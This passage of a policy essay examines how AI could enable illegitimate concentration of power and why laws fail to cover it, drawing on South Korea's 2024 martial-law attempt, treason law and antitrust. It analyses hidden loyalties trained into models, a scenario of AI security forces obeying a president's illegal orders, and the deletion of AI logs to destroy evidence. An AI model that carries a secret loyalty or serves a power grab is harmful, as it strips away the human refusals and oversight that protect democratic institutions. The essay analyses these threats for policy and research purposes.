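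Newness does not fully explain the omission, though. Loss of control is also a recent subject for legislation, but the EU's code of practice makes assessing it compulsory and California's law includes a version of it. The White House accord of September 2026 and Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 also contain less about concentrated power than the EU's code of 2025, whereas later texts would contain more if newness were the only reason.

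Outside legislatures, the debate about loss of control did start earlier. One Delphi participant chose it as a top concern "for classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons", evidently expecting other experts to recognise the names of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI takeover for many years. Lawmakers' advisers had no equally famous argument about power concentration to draw on. Newness may therefore explain why the earliest laws omit power concentration, but it is a weaker excuse for texts written in late 2026.

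Lawmakers have legislated on misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities, which are also speculative risks, so speculativeness would not by itself explain why they left out power concentration. The Delphi experts gave AI pursuing its own goals roughly a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, about the same as power centralization. Saeri and colleagues note that estimates are especially hard to calibrate where history provides no base rate, as with misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and power centralization.

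### Harms that are hard to count

Another explanation is that lawmakers define serious harm by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage, while a seizure of power may cause few deaths and little damage. If so, legal texts that use numerical thresholds for harm will not mention power concentration.

This prediction holds. California's law, New York's law and Anthropic's draft all use such thresholds, and none includes power concentration. The EU's definition of systemic risk has no such threshold, and the code that accompanies it mentions "concentration of power". The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which counts the erosion of civil liberties as an adverse incident, and Italy's principle protecting democratic life have no threshold either. But the laws of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam also lack these thresholds and still omit power concentration, so the absence of a threshold is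 not enough to bring the risk in. With so few texts, the pattern could also be partly chance.

Legislators could have measured political harm. The scale in the Delphi study has a column for democratic norms, which rises from minor irregularities through systematic voter suppression to authoritarian takeover and lock-in. The study adapted its scale from others published in 2023 and 2024, before California passed its law. It acknowledges that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. Authoritarian lock-in, for instance, might belong beside 100 million deaths rather than one million. A court would probably find such a scale harder to apply than a death count, and a company would find it easier to dispute.

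The deeper reason may be that lawmakers most readily address risks that resemble ones they already regulate. Hung and colleagues found that privacy and system security, which fit established regulatory categories, tend to be covered more widely. They suggest that social and economic risks are covered less because they involve contested values, affect many groups at once and have no obvious person to hold responsible. The MIT AI Risk Initiative likewise suggests that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is and whether legal or technical frameworks for it exist.

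This explanation fits the evidence better than its rivals because it accounts for the thin coverage of environmental harm and inequality as well as power concentration. It also explains why recent American texts are so similar. Legislators who want to regulate biological weapons or cyberattacks can borrow from decades of law on both. After California turned those subjects into a definition of catastrophic risk, New York adopted the same definition and Anthropic's draft used the same numbers. An omission in the first law could therefore spread without anyone deciding on it again. Adding a new kind of harm is harder than copying the definition, because it requires reopening a settled compromise.

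Lawmakers also lack an agreed remedy to copy. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the effect on concentration of power as one of seven factors to weigh in designing any AI rule. It notes that a rule which decentralises the AI industry may be harder to enforce. This advice is sensible, but it treats concentrated power as a side effect of regulating something else, so a legislator could follow it without giving anyone the duty to prevent a coup.

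### Duties that fall on developers

Most frontier AI laws regulate companies, while much of the risk comes from governments. If this were why the laws leave out power concentration, they would restrict how companies could gain power but not how officials could.

The choice of whom to regulate explains only part of the gap. The laws leave out most of what officials could do, through exclusions for lawful federal activity, defence or national security, but they also leave out most of what companies could do. A legislature that already requires developers to test whether their models can help people make biological weapons could just as easily require them to test for secret loyalties. None of the laws does, even though the people best placed to create a secret loyalty work for the developers they regulate.

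*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that rules such as the EU AI Act's risk tiers, which sort AI systems by how people use them, take effect after developers have settled a system's capabilities and design. As a result, questions about who controls the technology at that earlier stage remain "comparatively underexamined". The argument works well for rules on hiring software or medical devices, but less well for California's law or the EU's rules on the most advanced models, which apply directly to developers and still concentrate on other dangers.

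### Few people are asking for a law

80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, who work on reducing the risk, and even fewer full time. As of September 2025, it knew of one public grant programme on the subject, worth $4 million, although more private funding was available.

Funding has grown since then. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* invited applications until 2 July 2026 for work in twelve areas, including secret loyalties, government use of AI and autonomous weapons. It expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. But it described the field as nascent, with too few people working on it directly.

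Some of the people most worried about the risk also hold back deliberately. 80,000 Hours ranks it among the world's most pressing problems but advises most readers to bear it in mind for now instead of working on it directly. It fears that publicity could give ideas to people who want power, provoke those who stand to gain, or start a scramble to move first. Longview Philanthropy excludes partisan proposals and warns that opponents could politicise the work. This caution may be wise, since a bill against self-coups would easily look like an attack on whoever holds office. But it also means that legislators hear from even fewer people than work on the risk.

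If a shortage of advocates caused the gap, the risk would appear mainly in texts written by specialists, rather than in laws passed in response to public pressure. The EU's code fits this pattern, because independent experts led the drafting. But environmental groups and trade unions have millions of members, and federal AI documents still seldom mention environmental harm or inequality, although they do so nearly twice as often as they mention power centralization. Those movements may focus on energy, planning and employment laws, which AGORA would usually leave out. Still, their example suggests that a few hundred more advocates would not be enough unless they could also describe a harm that a statute could cover and propose a rule to address it.

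### Do officials benefit from the gap?

A more cynical explanation is that lawmakers benefit from exempting themselves. If so, we would expect their laws to exempt the state and restrict its rivals.

China's rules match this prediction closely, since they forbid AI content that incites subversion but don't limit the leadership's own use of AI. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill partly matches it, because it counts weaponisation only by adversaries of the US government. The exemptions for defence and national security are weaker evidence, because many have more ordinary explanations. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and an American state has little authority over the lawful activities of the federal government. California's legislators added their federal exclusion by amendment, so someone had considered it, but they don't run the federal government, and it is hard to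 see how the exclusion would increase their own power.

Self-interest should also have made officials keen to stop company leaders from gaining power over the state, but the laws barely address this. 80,000 Hours expects most powerful people to lose out if a small group takes control, so officials outside that group have a selfish reason to support laws against a takeover.

A milder version of the explanation is more plausible. Officials may neglect limits on their power because they find them inconvenient or expect to remain in charge, even if they don't want unchecked power. The text of the laws can't confirm this, because it would look the same if nobody had thought of the problem. Better evidence would be a legislature debating a specific limit on its own government's use of AI and then rejecting it.

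### Trust in existing law

Legislators may also believe that other laws and institutions already deal with the problem. Democracies have laws against overthrowing the government, as well as elections, courts and rules on monopolies. On this view, an AI law does not need to forbid AI-enabled coups because coups are already illegal.

If this explanation were right, AI laws would leave out whatever other laws already prohibit, and on the whole they don't. California's list includes cyberattacks, extortion and theft, which were all crimes long before the state passed its AI law. Lawmakers evidently saw some value in making developers look for these dangers in advance, even though prosecutors could punish people afterwards. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a coup, because if it succeeds, the people behind it control the prosecutors.

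Some evidence supports this explanation. Only 93 of the 684 federal documents mention finance, although the Delphi experts rated the sector extremely vulnerable to most AI risks. Hung and colleagues point out that general laws already regulate finance heavily, which may reduce the need for new ones. Lawmakers could be making the same judgement about political power, and they may be right about some ways of gaining it. A chief executive who ordered an armed attack on parliament would break the law whether the attackers were soldiers or machines. It is less clear that any existing offence covers an engineer who trains a hidden loyalty into a model years before anyone uses it.

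## Do treason laws and constitutional checks already cover it?

Existing laws may already cover AI-enabled power concentration. Seizing power by force is a serious crime in nearly every country, and constitutions allow courts, legislatures and voters to stop or remove a leader who breaks the law. If these protections work, an AI law that forbade coups would add little, just as a law against murder by drone would add little to existing murder laws.

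### Laws against overthrowing the government

The US Constitution defines treason narrowly, as levying war against the United States or helping its enemies, but federal law has broader offences for uprisings at home. Section 2383 of Title 18 of the US Code punishes anyone who incites, assists or takes part in a rebellion or insurrection against federal authority. The penalty is up to ten years in prison and a ban on holding federal office. Section 2384 covers seditious conspiracy, in which two or more people agree to overthrow the government by force or to use force to obstruct federal law. The agreement itself is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so the police don't have to wait for an attack.

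Under section 81 of Germany's Criminal Code, high treason means using or threatening force to undermine the existence of the Federal Republic or change its constitutional order. An attempt counts as the full offence, and the normal penalty is life imprisonment or at least ten years. Section 83 punishes people who prepare a specific act of high treason, and section 138 makes it a crime not to report such a plan in time after learning of it. In December 2022 German police arrested 25 people over an alleged plan to storm the parliament, and prosecutors charged the suspected leaders with preparing high treason.

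These offences aren't limited to particular weapons in either country, so they cover many AI-enabled coups. If an American chief executive and an engineer agreed to plant a secret loyalty in military AI so that they could later overthrow the government by force, the agreement alone would make them guilty of seditious conspiracy. In Germany, a colleague who found out about a similar plan would have to report it.

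But the wording of these laws leaves gaps. Seditious conspiracy requires force, and German high treason requires force or the threat of it. A group with advanced AI might instead take over ministries by deceiving officials or locking rivals out of computer systems, and courts have rarely had to decide when a cyberattack counts as force. Seditious conspiracy also requires at least two people, so it would not cover a leader whose only accomplices were AI systems, although the rebellion offence might still apply. An engineer who hid a loyalty in a model in case it proved useful later, with no particular coup in mind, might be guilty only of fraud or a computer crime.

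### Why punishment may come too late

Prosecutors can stop a plot early only if they discover it and are free to act. A plotter who succeeds can dismiss them, and one who fails may still escape punishment if an ally later takes office. Stewart Rhodes, the founder of the Oath Keepers militia, received an 18-year prison sentence for seditious conspiracy over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. President Trump commuted the sentence in January 2025.

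Heads of government often have extra protection. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president who organised a military coup to hold onto power would be immune. The majority thought such warnings were greatly exaggerated, and no court has yet had to decide the question. Justice Department policy also rules out charging a sitting president. South Korea's constitution protects its president from most charges while in office, but not from charges of insurrection or treason.

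The threat of prison probably deters the people a coup leader needs more than it deters the leader. A colonel who receives an illegal order has to consider what will happen if the coup fails, and has much less to gain than the leader if it succeeds. Prison can't deter an AI system, so replacing colonels with AI would remove many of the people whom criminal law is most likely to deter.

Criminal law rarely reaches leaders who entrench themselves by lawful steps. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016) calls this executive aggrandizement. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, through changes that make it harder for the opposition to challenge them. They usually do this legally, using friendly parliamentary majorities, referendums or new constitutions. A government might tighten the rules for broadcasters one year and change how judges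 are appointed the next. Bermeo's examples include Turkey and Ecuador. None of these steps has to be a crime, and the courts may no longer be independent enough to object by the time the combined effect is obvious.

Bermeo found that classic coups, self-coups and blatant election-day fraud had become less common since the Cold War, while executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken checks on their power by legal means, had become more common. Treason law is therefore weakest against a method that would-be autocrats increasingly favour. AI might make force attractive again by removing the need for willing soldiers, but it could also speed up executive aggrandizement.

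### Which checks depend on people refusing?

Constitutional checks can apply before anyone commits a crime, but most of them depend on people acting on an institution's decision. This is true of both court rulings and elections. Voters can reject a president, but someone has to count the votes honestly, and the guards and civil servants have to start taking orders from the winner.

A legislature can investigate a leader, remove the leader from office or withhold money. Withholding money is somewhat different because it doesn't require anyone to disobey the leader. Soldiers may stop turning up if nobody pays them. AI systems the government already owned would need electricity and repairs but no wages, so cutting off funds would take longer to have an effect.

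Of the constitutional checks, federalism depends least on officials disobeying orders. American states have their own police, prosecutors and election officials, who don't work for the president, and presidential pardons don't cover state crimes. Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), argues that while the United States lacks a consensus on AI, federalism prevents any single institution or person from having unfettered control over the future. The article is about who should regulate AI, but a similar argument applies to the use of force. A governor whose police used separate AI systems would keep some independence even if the federal government were fully automated. However, the president can take command of a state's National Guard in some circumstances, and state police could not match an automated army. If both levels of government used models from the same supplier, a secret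 loyalty in those models could compromise both at once.

American service members must disobey orders that are clearly illegal, and Germany's law on soldiers forbids them to follow an order if doing so would be a crime. These rules depend on a person who hears the order, recognises that it is illegal and is willing to risk refusing.

### South Korea on 3 December 2024

South Korea was an unlikely place for a self-coup. According to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*, it had been a stable democracy since 1987, with four peaceful changes of government, and nobody had declared martial law since 1979. But President Yoon Suk Yeol was in a bitter conflict with the National Assembly, where the opposition majority had proposed 22 impeachment motions against officials during his term and was trying to cut his budget.

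South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in a war or comparable emergency. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (Moon, 2025), an English translation of the Constitutional Court's verdict, describes how Yoon failed to follow the required procedure. He briefly told the prime minister and nine other cabinet members what he intended, gave them no chance to debate it and declared martial law without their signatures. A decree then banned the activities of the National Assembly, regional assemblies and political parties.

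Soldiers arrived at the Assembly by helicopter, and some broke windows to get in. Yoon told commanders to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people" before enough members had gathered to vote. He called the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade. The defence minister told the head of military counterintelligence to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and the party leaders. Other troops entered the National Election Commission without a warrant, confiscated staff members' phones and filmed its computer systems.

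The senior officials mostly did as Yoon asked, but the plan broke down among the people who had to carry it out. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* describes soldiers hesitating in front of angry citizens who blocked them with their bare hands. According to I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*, soldiers and police followed the illegal orders half-heartedly, and some actively resisted. Some lawmakers climbed over the wall to get into the Assembly. Within two and a half hours of the declaration, the Assembly had voted to demand an end to martial law, with the support of some members of Yoon's own party.

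The constitution obliged President Yoon to comply with the vote to end martial law, but The Asia Business Daily reports that, in the Supreme Court's view, martial law continues until the president lifts it. In 1952 a South Korean president ignored a similar vote, whereas Yoon complied about six hours after declaring martial law. I-CONnect attributes the difference to how citizens, soldiers, police and officials responded.

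The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, a week after a first attempt failed because too few members took part. On 4 April 2025 all eight justices of the Constitutional Court, including those Yoon or his party had appointed, voted to remove him. They rejected his argument that he had meant martial law only as a warning, and ruled that the quick end to the crisis did not make his actions less serious, since the Assembly had been able to vote only because citizens resisted and the security forces were passive. The presidential office lowered its flag 20 minutes after the decision, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

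The criminal cases have taken longer. On 19 February 2026, a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains two parts of the judgment that would matter in an AI-enabled coup. The court held that a president can commit insurrection even by using a constitutional power such as martial law, if the aim is to stop the legislature from working for a considerable time. It also held that sending armed troops into the Assembly was violent enough to be insurrection, even without prolonged fighting or many deaths. A bloodless coup by AI-controlled forces could therefore be an insurrection, although it would probably fall below the casualty threshold in California's AI law.

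The court sentenced the former defence minister to 30 years in prison and the former police chief to 12. It acquitted two other defendants because prosecutors had not proved that the two knew of the plan's unconstitutional purpose and agreed to it. These prison terms give future police chiefs a strong reason to refuse to take part in a similar plan.

Hwang's *Two years after martial law* (2026) reports that the verdict on Yoon's appeal against his life sentence is due on 26 January 2027. Prosecutors have asked for the death penalty, which is the only sentence other than life imprisonment that the law allows for the leader of an insurrection, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026). A seven-year sentence, mainly for using the presidential guard to obstruct his arrest, became final in July 2026.

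On 4 December 2026 an appeal court reduced Yoon's sentence in another case from 30 years to 23, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The court found that he had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction and create the conditions for martial law. Unlike the soldiers at the Assembly, the drone unit carried out its operation. This is only one example, but a covert operation by a small technical unit gives far fewer people the chance to object.

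### The same night with obedient AI

No country's security forces are automated enough to repeat these events without human soldiers. But suppose the troops, police, intelligence staff, presidential guards and administrative officials had all been capable AI systems loyal only to the president, while the lawmakers, judges and citizens were still human.

| Check | What happened | With AI obeying the president | Does it survive? |
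|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet debate | Yoon avoided it | He could avoid it again | No |
| Refusal by soldiers and police | Many hesitated and some resisted | The AI systems seal the building and detain members | No |
| Crowds at the Assembly | They delayed the troops | The machines don't hesitate, though clearing the crowd might require violence | Weakly |
| Vote to end martial law | It passed within two and a half hours | It passes only if a majority can still meet | Perhaps |
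| Compliance with the vote | Yoon lifted martial law | He could ignore the vote, as in 1952 | No |
| Impeachment and removal | The Assembly and court removed him | Lawmakers and judges who remain free can still decide, but the state keeps obeying him | On paper |
| Prosecution | Yoon received a life sentence | Investigators can't get past his guards | Only if he loses control |

The remaining checks are mostly decisions by people outside the executive. They could matter a great deal, because a court ruling might persuade foreign governments to cut ties or workers to strike, at least while the economy still needed human workers. But nobody inside the government would have to choose between the president and the constitution, the choice that decided the outcome in 2024.

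Obedient AI would not guarantee success. The criminal court found that Yoon's plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to restrict live ammunition and direct force. A president unwilling to hurt people might still have backed down in front of a large crowd. But AI could have helped produce a better plan, such as one that detained lawmakers before the announcement. It could also have left prosecutors with less evidence, because commanders can testify about illegal orders they receive, while a president might be able to delete an AI system's logs.

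The result depends heavily on the assumption of singular loyalty. AI built to refuse illegal orders, often called law-following AI, might have been a stronger check than the soldiers were, because all of it could have refused at once. The treason laws described above do not require a government to buy law-following AI.

### Gaining power without breaking the law

Yoon's attempt failed partly because it was so obvious. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes how an American president could gain similar control within existing constitutional law. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, argues that the main limits on presidential power have always been practical. The president is nominally in charge of nearly three million employees, but one person can't know what they are all doing. Officials can delay an order,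 misread it or never learn what the president wants.

AI could remove that limit. Rozenshtein imagines training a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then using it to check every government memo and recommendation against the president's likely preferences. The president could then have an "opinion" on wetland permits or organic food labels without having thought about them. This would put into practice the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch and which the Supreme Court has increasingly accepted.

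Four other mechanisms would extend what the president can do:

- AI-enabled attacks could create a nearly permanent emergency, and courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies. More than 40 declared national emergencies were already in force in 2025.
- Automated surveillance could detect every breach of a law. Congress has often set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would pursue only serious cases.
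- The government could flood the public with messages tailored to each person, because the First Amendment doesn't restrict the government's own speech.
- Military and intelligence agencies could use AI that outsiders can't inspect and that acts too fast for Congress to intervene.

These mechanisms resemble Bermeo's executive aggrandizement, except that the president might not need to change any laws. They also require far less advanced AI than a military coup would. Rozenshtein says existing tools, or tools likely within a few years, would be enough. Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to analyse video, already allows 20 people to do work that once took 2,000.

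Most of the evidence, though, consists of legal reasoning and invented scenarios. In the closest real example of political control, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office under President Trump, used an AI model to sort federal workers' replies to an email asking them to accept new conditions or resign. That is a much smaller task than directing three million people. An automated enforcement system might identify everyone who had overstayed a visa, but the government would still need people to arrest them and judges to hear their cases. As Rozenshtein acknowledges, the Supreme Court has also sometimes ruled against presidents during emergencies, including over detention after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

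The contrast between practical and constitutional limits is also overstated. In South Korea, the constitution gave lawmakers a specific vote to hold and gave soldiers a reason to doubt their orders. The soldiers' half-hearted obedience might only have delayed Yoon without those rules, and the rules might have had no effect if the soldiers had fully obeyed him.

DiNapoli (2026), in a response to Rozenshtein, considers how a model centred on the Oval Office could change how the government makes decisions and keeps records. Judges and auditors rely on those records to find out who decided what. *The Digital Gorilla* notes that the standards courts use to review official decisions still assume a human decision-maker. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to reach the federal workforce eventually, whichever administration is in office. They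 present their work as a research agenda, and legal scholars have only begun to study how courts could respond.

### Could AI strengthen the other branches?

AI could also help the institutions that check the executive. A legislature's staff could use it to read every contract a ministry signs, and auditors could search millions of payments for signs that officials were secretly funding a private militia. FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, already uses algorithms to monitor 600 billion transactions a day. Courts could work through urgent cases faster, which would help if a government tried to act before anyone could stop it.

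Rozenshtein, who thinks government should use AI, proposes several ways to build this capacity. An independent inspector general for AI would have technical experts with access to classified systems. Congress would restore its Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body it closed in 1995, and courts could appoint AI experts as advisers. Rozenshtein is less confident about these remedies than about the diagnosis. Inspectors may grow too close to the agencies they inspect, classification could block scrutiny of the most important systems, and lawmakers who understand the technology may still defer to the president.

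Better oversight would help most against slow entrenchment, where it is hard to notice a pattern among many lawful steps while there is still time to vote or sue. It would help less against an open move like Yoon's televised declaration of martial law on 3 December 2024, when everyone knew what was happening. Even against slow entrenchment, Congress and the courts would need AI about as good as the president's and access to the executive's data. A president with exclusive access to the best models could withhold both.

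## How far can competition law prevent it?

Competition law (antitrust in the US) could make exclusive access to the best AI less likely by keeping several companies close to the frontier. Competition authorities can also act before anyone commits a crime. But they need to show harm to competition in a market, and a group can gain political power without harming competition.

### Three tools and their legal tests

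**Merger control** lets authorities block or change deals between companies. It applies only when one company acquires another or gains enough control over it, so it does not cover a company that grows without buying others. The companies usually also have to exceed a size threshold. US law forbids deals that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, and EU law forbids those that would significantly impede effective competition.

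Rules against **abuse of dominance** apply to companies that are already powerful, and dominance itself is legal in both the EU and the United States. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, for example by forcing customers to buy one product in order to get another. A violation of the American equivalent, section 2 of the Sherman Act, requires both monopoly power in a defined market and conduct that shut out rivals, so a monopoly that results from a better product, business skill or luck is lawful.

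The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for large platforms in advance, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove harm each time. The duties fall on "gatekeepers", companies that have a significant impact on the EU market, run an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and hold an entrenched position. The Commission presumes that a company meets these criteria if its user numbers and its revenue or market value exceed set thresholds, and can designate other companies after an investigation. The gateway must also be a type of service on a fixed list, which includes search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Generative AI is not a separate category on that list.

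### The partnership reviews

Large technology companies have mostly bought stakes in leading AI developers rather than acquiring them outright, which makes merger control harder to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reappointed him within days. The law firm Macfarlanes recalls suggestions that Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had an important role in his return. In December 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) invited comments on the partnership between the two companies (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023).

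The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had moved from "material influence" over OpenAI to de facto control. It considered Microsoft's investment, its role in OpenAI's governance and its supply of computing power, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority closed investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI partnership*. In March 2025, after 15 months, it concluded that Microsoft had not gained de facto control, so it could not review the deal. A CMA director warned that this decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, as ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reports.

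The law firm Weil counts five such British investigations, none of which led the CMA to block a deal or impose conditions.

| Partnership | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | Outside merger rules, May 2024 | Microsoft gained no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Cleared, September 2024 | Hiring most of Inflection's team counted as a merger, but did little harm to competition |
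| Amazon and Anthropic | Outside merger rules, September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | Outside merger rules, November 2024 | Google gained no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside merger rules, March 2025 | Microsoft had not gained de facto control |

The EU reached a similar result. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then its competition commissioner, announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, but that the Commission would look further at the two companies' exclusivity terms.

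In these reviews, the authorities came close to asking who can give an AI company orders, which matters for power concentration. But they examined control only to find out whether they had jurisdiction. If the CMA had found that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it would then have assessed the effect on competition, not what Microsoft's leaders might do with the models.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could look more widely, because section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of an offence. In January 2024 it sent orders to five companies about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC put the total investment at more than $20 billion. Its staff published their findings a year later. MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025) lists possible effects on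 access to computing power and engineers among the staff's concerns. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, added in the agency's announcement that such partnerships can lock companies in and reveal sensitive information.

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) states that it does not assess whether anyone acted illegally. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, agreed with only part of the report and stressed AI's promise for innovation and growth.

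### Chips, cloud and models in 2026

Authorities have since turned to the companies that supply AI developers. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes a reported FTC investigation of Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies and now competes with them in data-centre chips. The US Justice Department is also looking into Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open AI models.

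The Hugging Face deal is probably the most relevant of these cases to exclusive access, because anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever its developer later decides. Regulators worry that Nvidia could steer Hugging Face's users towards its own chips and software. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to other suppliers, and EU regulators are scrutinising that promise. Even if Nvidia honours it, open models could still fall far behind the models that leading companies keep private.

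EU merger rules may not cover the deal. They normally apply only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU turnover, and Hugging Face's annual revenue is $150 million worldwide. Nvidia has challenged the Commission's right to review its purchase of Run:ai, a start-up that also fell below the threshold, and an EU court is due to rule in December 2026. Turnover is a poor guide to political risk, since a developer could have an extremely capable model and few sales.

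The Commission has been more flexible about cloud computing. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure were gatekeepers, though neither met the DMA's numerical criteria, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost reports that the Commission saw their AI tools as a decisive factor when businesses chose a cloud provider. In October, the decision was in draft, according to Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026). Gatekeeper status would allow the Commission to require unbundled services and interoperability, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. Easier switching would make it harder for a cloud company to exploit an AI developer's dependence on it.

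Cases about AI models themselves have mostly grown out of older disputes over Google. In 2020 the US Justice Department sued Google for illegally monopolising search. The judge found that it had, and in September 2025 also barred it from exclusive distribution contracts for its Gemini AI app. The two sides are still arguing about remedies, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* shows. Turkey opened a formal investigation of Google in autumn 2026, and Antitrust Intelligence's *Turkish Regulatory Pressure Mounts Over Google's AI Features* (2026) connects that investigation to Google's AI products.

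Such cases may be too slow for AI. David Lawrence of the Justice Department admitted that American enforcers "probably waited too long" in an earlier phase of the internet (MLex, 2026). A six-year lawsuit could not stop a company whose lead became decisive within months. Fines may not deter the largest firms either. The EU fined Alphabet, Google's parent company, €890 million for favouring its own services and restricting app developers (Law360, *Google Fined €890M By EU For Restricting Competition*), but Alphabet earns about that much revenue in a day.

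### Is antitrust meant to protect democracy?

Some lawyers argue that antitrust has always had a political purpose. Senator John Sherman, after whom the 1890 Sherman Act is named, told Congress that a country unwilling to endure a king should not endure one over the production and sale of necessities. Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the FTC, wrote in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979) that excluding political values from antitrust was "bad history, bad policy, and bad law." He feared that concentrated economic power would breed antidemocratic pressures, and that the state would inevitably intervene more in an economy dominated by a few giant companies. The second fear applies well to AI, because a government might take over or join forces with an AI company that had become too powerful to leave alone.

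Khan and the law professor Tim Wu revived this tradition. Khan's *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) argued that judges who focus on short-term prices miss the power a platform gains over businesses that depend on it. Wu's *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) linked industrial monopolies to the rise of fascism in the 1930s.

The opposing view is the consumer-welfare standard, which Robert Bork popularised in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). It treats conduct as illegal only if it harms consumers through higher prices, lower output, worse quality or less innovation. Its supporters say that judges can measure these effects but have no reliable way to measure excessive political influence. A political standard could also be abused. A president who could break up any company with too much influence might start with a critical newspaper or an AI company that refused to build a model loyal to the president.

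American courts have applied the consumer-welfare standard since the Supreme Court called the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription" in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979). When a federal judge rejected the FTC's attempt to break up Meta in November 2025, the decision depended on whether TikTok and YouTube competed with Meta, not on its founder's political power. EU courts have somewhat more room to intervene because they also protect the structure of competition, but this still refers to the structure of a market.

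Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division in 2025, took a position between the two. She warned that AI could give a few companies even more control over speech than digital platforms have, and argued that economic competition and competition between viewpoints are closely linked. Courts could accept part of this argument without changing their standard, since less variety and lower quality also harm consumers. This approach would help most against biased AI advisers, because companies sell those to the public.

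### A model that nobody outside can buy

Suppose a developer builds a model far stronger than anything on the market and uses it only internally, to automate research, plan strategy and advise the chief executive. Because the developer doesn't sell access, the model has no price and no market share.

Merger control would apply only if the developer bought another company or an investor gained control of the developer. The DMA would not apply, because it covers services that connect businesses with outside users. Even if the developer were already a gatekeeper for its search engine, those duties would not require it to share a private model.

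An abuse case is easier to imagine. The company might dominate the market for older models, and rivals could argue that it was abusing that position by refusing to supply the new one. In the United States they would probably lose. The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies have no general duty to help their competitors. It has made an exception for a company that ended a profitable arrangement with a rival, but this developer never offered the model to anyone. EU courts are more willing to order access, though they normally require proof that rivals can't do without the product and that refusal would eliminate competition. They relaxed this test in 2025 for platforms built for others to use, but a private model is not that kind of platform.

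The developer might also use its model to produce better software or medicines, and it would then gain market share that authorities could measure. They could act if the developer shut out competitors unfairly, but not just because its products were better. If it used the model to win over legislators or to build hidden loyalties into military systems, there might be no affected market.

The FTC's power to order a study may be more useful here than any of the three tools. The agency could ask developers what models they keep for internal use, how capable those models are and who controls them. It could not force a company to release a model based on a study alone, and a forced release might help terrorists. But officials outside the company would at least know that the model existed.

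### Who is beyond its reach?

Competition law hardly constrains the state. EU rules apply to organisations engaged in economic activity, not to police forces or armies exercising public powers. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that even the Postal Service was exempt from the Sherman Act, because it was part of the federal government. A government that developed its own frontier model and reserved it for the head of state would not break antitrust law. American law also generally protects companies that lobby for rules harmful to their rivals, so a company could use AI to tailor its appeals to each legislator without breaching the Sherman Act.

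Another gap in competition law is control of a company by a few insiders. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has more than 60% of the votes at Meta. American courts treat a company and its wholly owned subsidiaries as a single actor, so they can't be found to have conspired with each other. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025) argues that insider control is growing because Delaware and Texas have changed their corporate laws in ways that protect insiders from other shareholders. Even a break-up might not end a founder's control. If shareholders received shares with the same voting rights in each new company, the founder would initially control them all.

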